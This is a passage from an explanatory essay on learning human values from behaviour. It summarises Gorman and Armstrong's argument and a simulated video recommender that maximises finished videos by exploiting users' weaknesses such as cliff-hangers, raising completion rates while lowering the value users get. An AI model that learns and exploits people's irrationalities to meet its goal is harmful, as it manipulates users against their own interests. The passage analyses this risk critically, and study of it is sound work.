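Sometimes there is no right answer for a judge to find, unlike in the cases above. Suppose a healthy man says he would rather die than live on a ventilator, but years later, on a ventilator, he wants to live. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a review which found that most patients' preferences about such care are stable, but roughly 30 percent of patients change theirs unpredictably. It also notes that a program may predict what a patient now thinks about a future illness rather than what he will want once he is ill. Two relatives who both knew the man perfectly could still disagree about which of his preferences to follow.

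Settling such cases requires a different kind of assumption. Gorman and Armstrong mention rules for resolving conflicts within a person, such as giving moral values more weight than tastes, and rules for improving preferences, such as removing prejudices the person is unaware of. Other rules would extend preferences to situations that nobody has met before. The woman with the ticket may have no view on whether lotteries should exist in a world where nobody needs money. If someone asks her, she may form a view on the spot, and that view might depend on how the question is worded.

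People have had little practice judging the goals of unfamiliar people or in unfamiliar situations, and labels from everyday life can't show how people would extend their judgements to these cases. Gorman and Armstrong think that writing out all the necessary assumptions by hand would be far too complex. They expect programmers to try some assumptions, watch what the AI learns, and revise them. Throughout this process, the AI would be learning how people behave before it had the right goals.

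### Knowing someone's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong think the most dangerous thing for such an AI to learn is people's irrationalities. To get its way, an AI that knows only what a person wants has to offer her something she values, while one that knows only her irrationalities can exploit them without giving her anything.

They illustrate this with a simulated system that recommends one video a day and earns a point whenever the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as its genre, and five that work on weaknesses, such as cliff-hangers. The chance that a user finishes a video is

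exp(−D² − d²)

where D measures how far the video is from her preferences and d how far it is from her weaknesses. Its value to her, compared with doing something else, is 10 − 100 × D², so her weaknesses affect what she watches but not what she gets out of it.

In a made-up example, she could be shown either of two videos. The first suits her tastes (D² = 0.05) but has few tricks (d² = 0.75). She would finish it 45 percent of the time, and it is worth 5 to her. The second suits her less (D² = 0.15) but has the right tricks (d² = 0.10). She would finish it 78 percent of the time, and it is worth −5 to her. A system that picks the video she is more likely to finish would choose the second.

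Gorman and Armstrong ran the simulation for 150 users. A system that had information about both users' preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 percent of its videos, which had an average value to them of about −2.4. A system that always chose what the user would most enjoy got them to finish 46 percent, but its videos had an average value of about 3. Systems that started with information about only the preferences or only the weaknesses were equally good at getting people to watch. The system that started with the weaknesses did more harm at first, while the other grew more harmful as it learned them.

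The simulation illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because Gorman and Armstrong assumed that weaknesses bring the user no value and made finished videos the system's only goal. With that goal, even the system that began with her preferences left her worse off than doing something else would have. They also cite a field experiment in which people clicked more because they couldn't find what they wanted, so a system that maximised clicks would have made their search harder.

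They conclude that an AI should learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and then inferring values from behaviour. This is sensible where possible, for instance when people can say what they want. But labels that would teach a machine to separate preferences from mistakes would also teach it about the mistakes. When the woman writes "I gave in again", a machine can learn that she would rather have kept her two dollars, and also that she is easier to sell to on Fridays.
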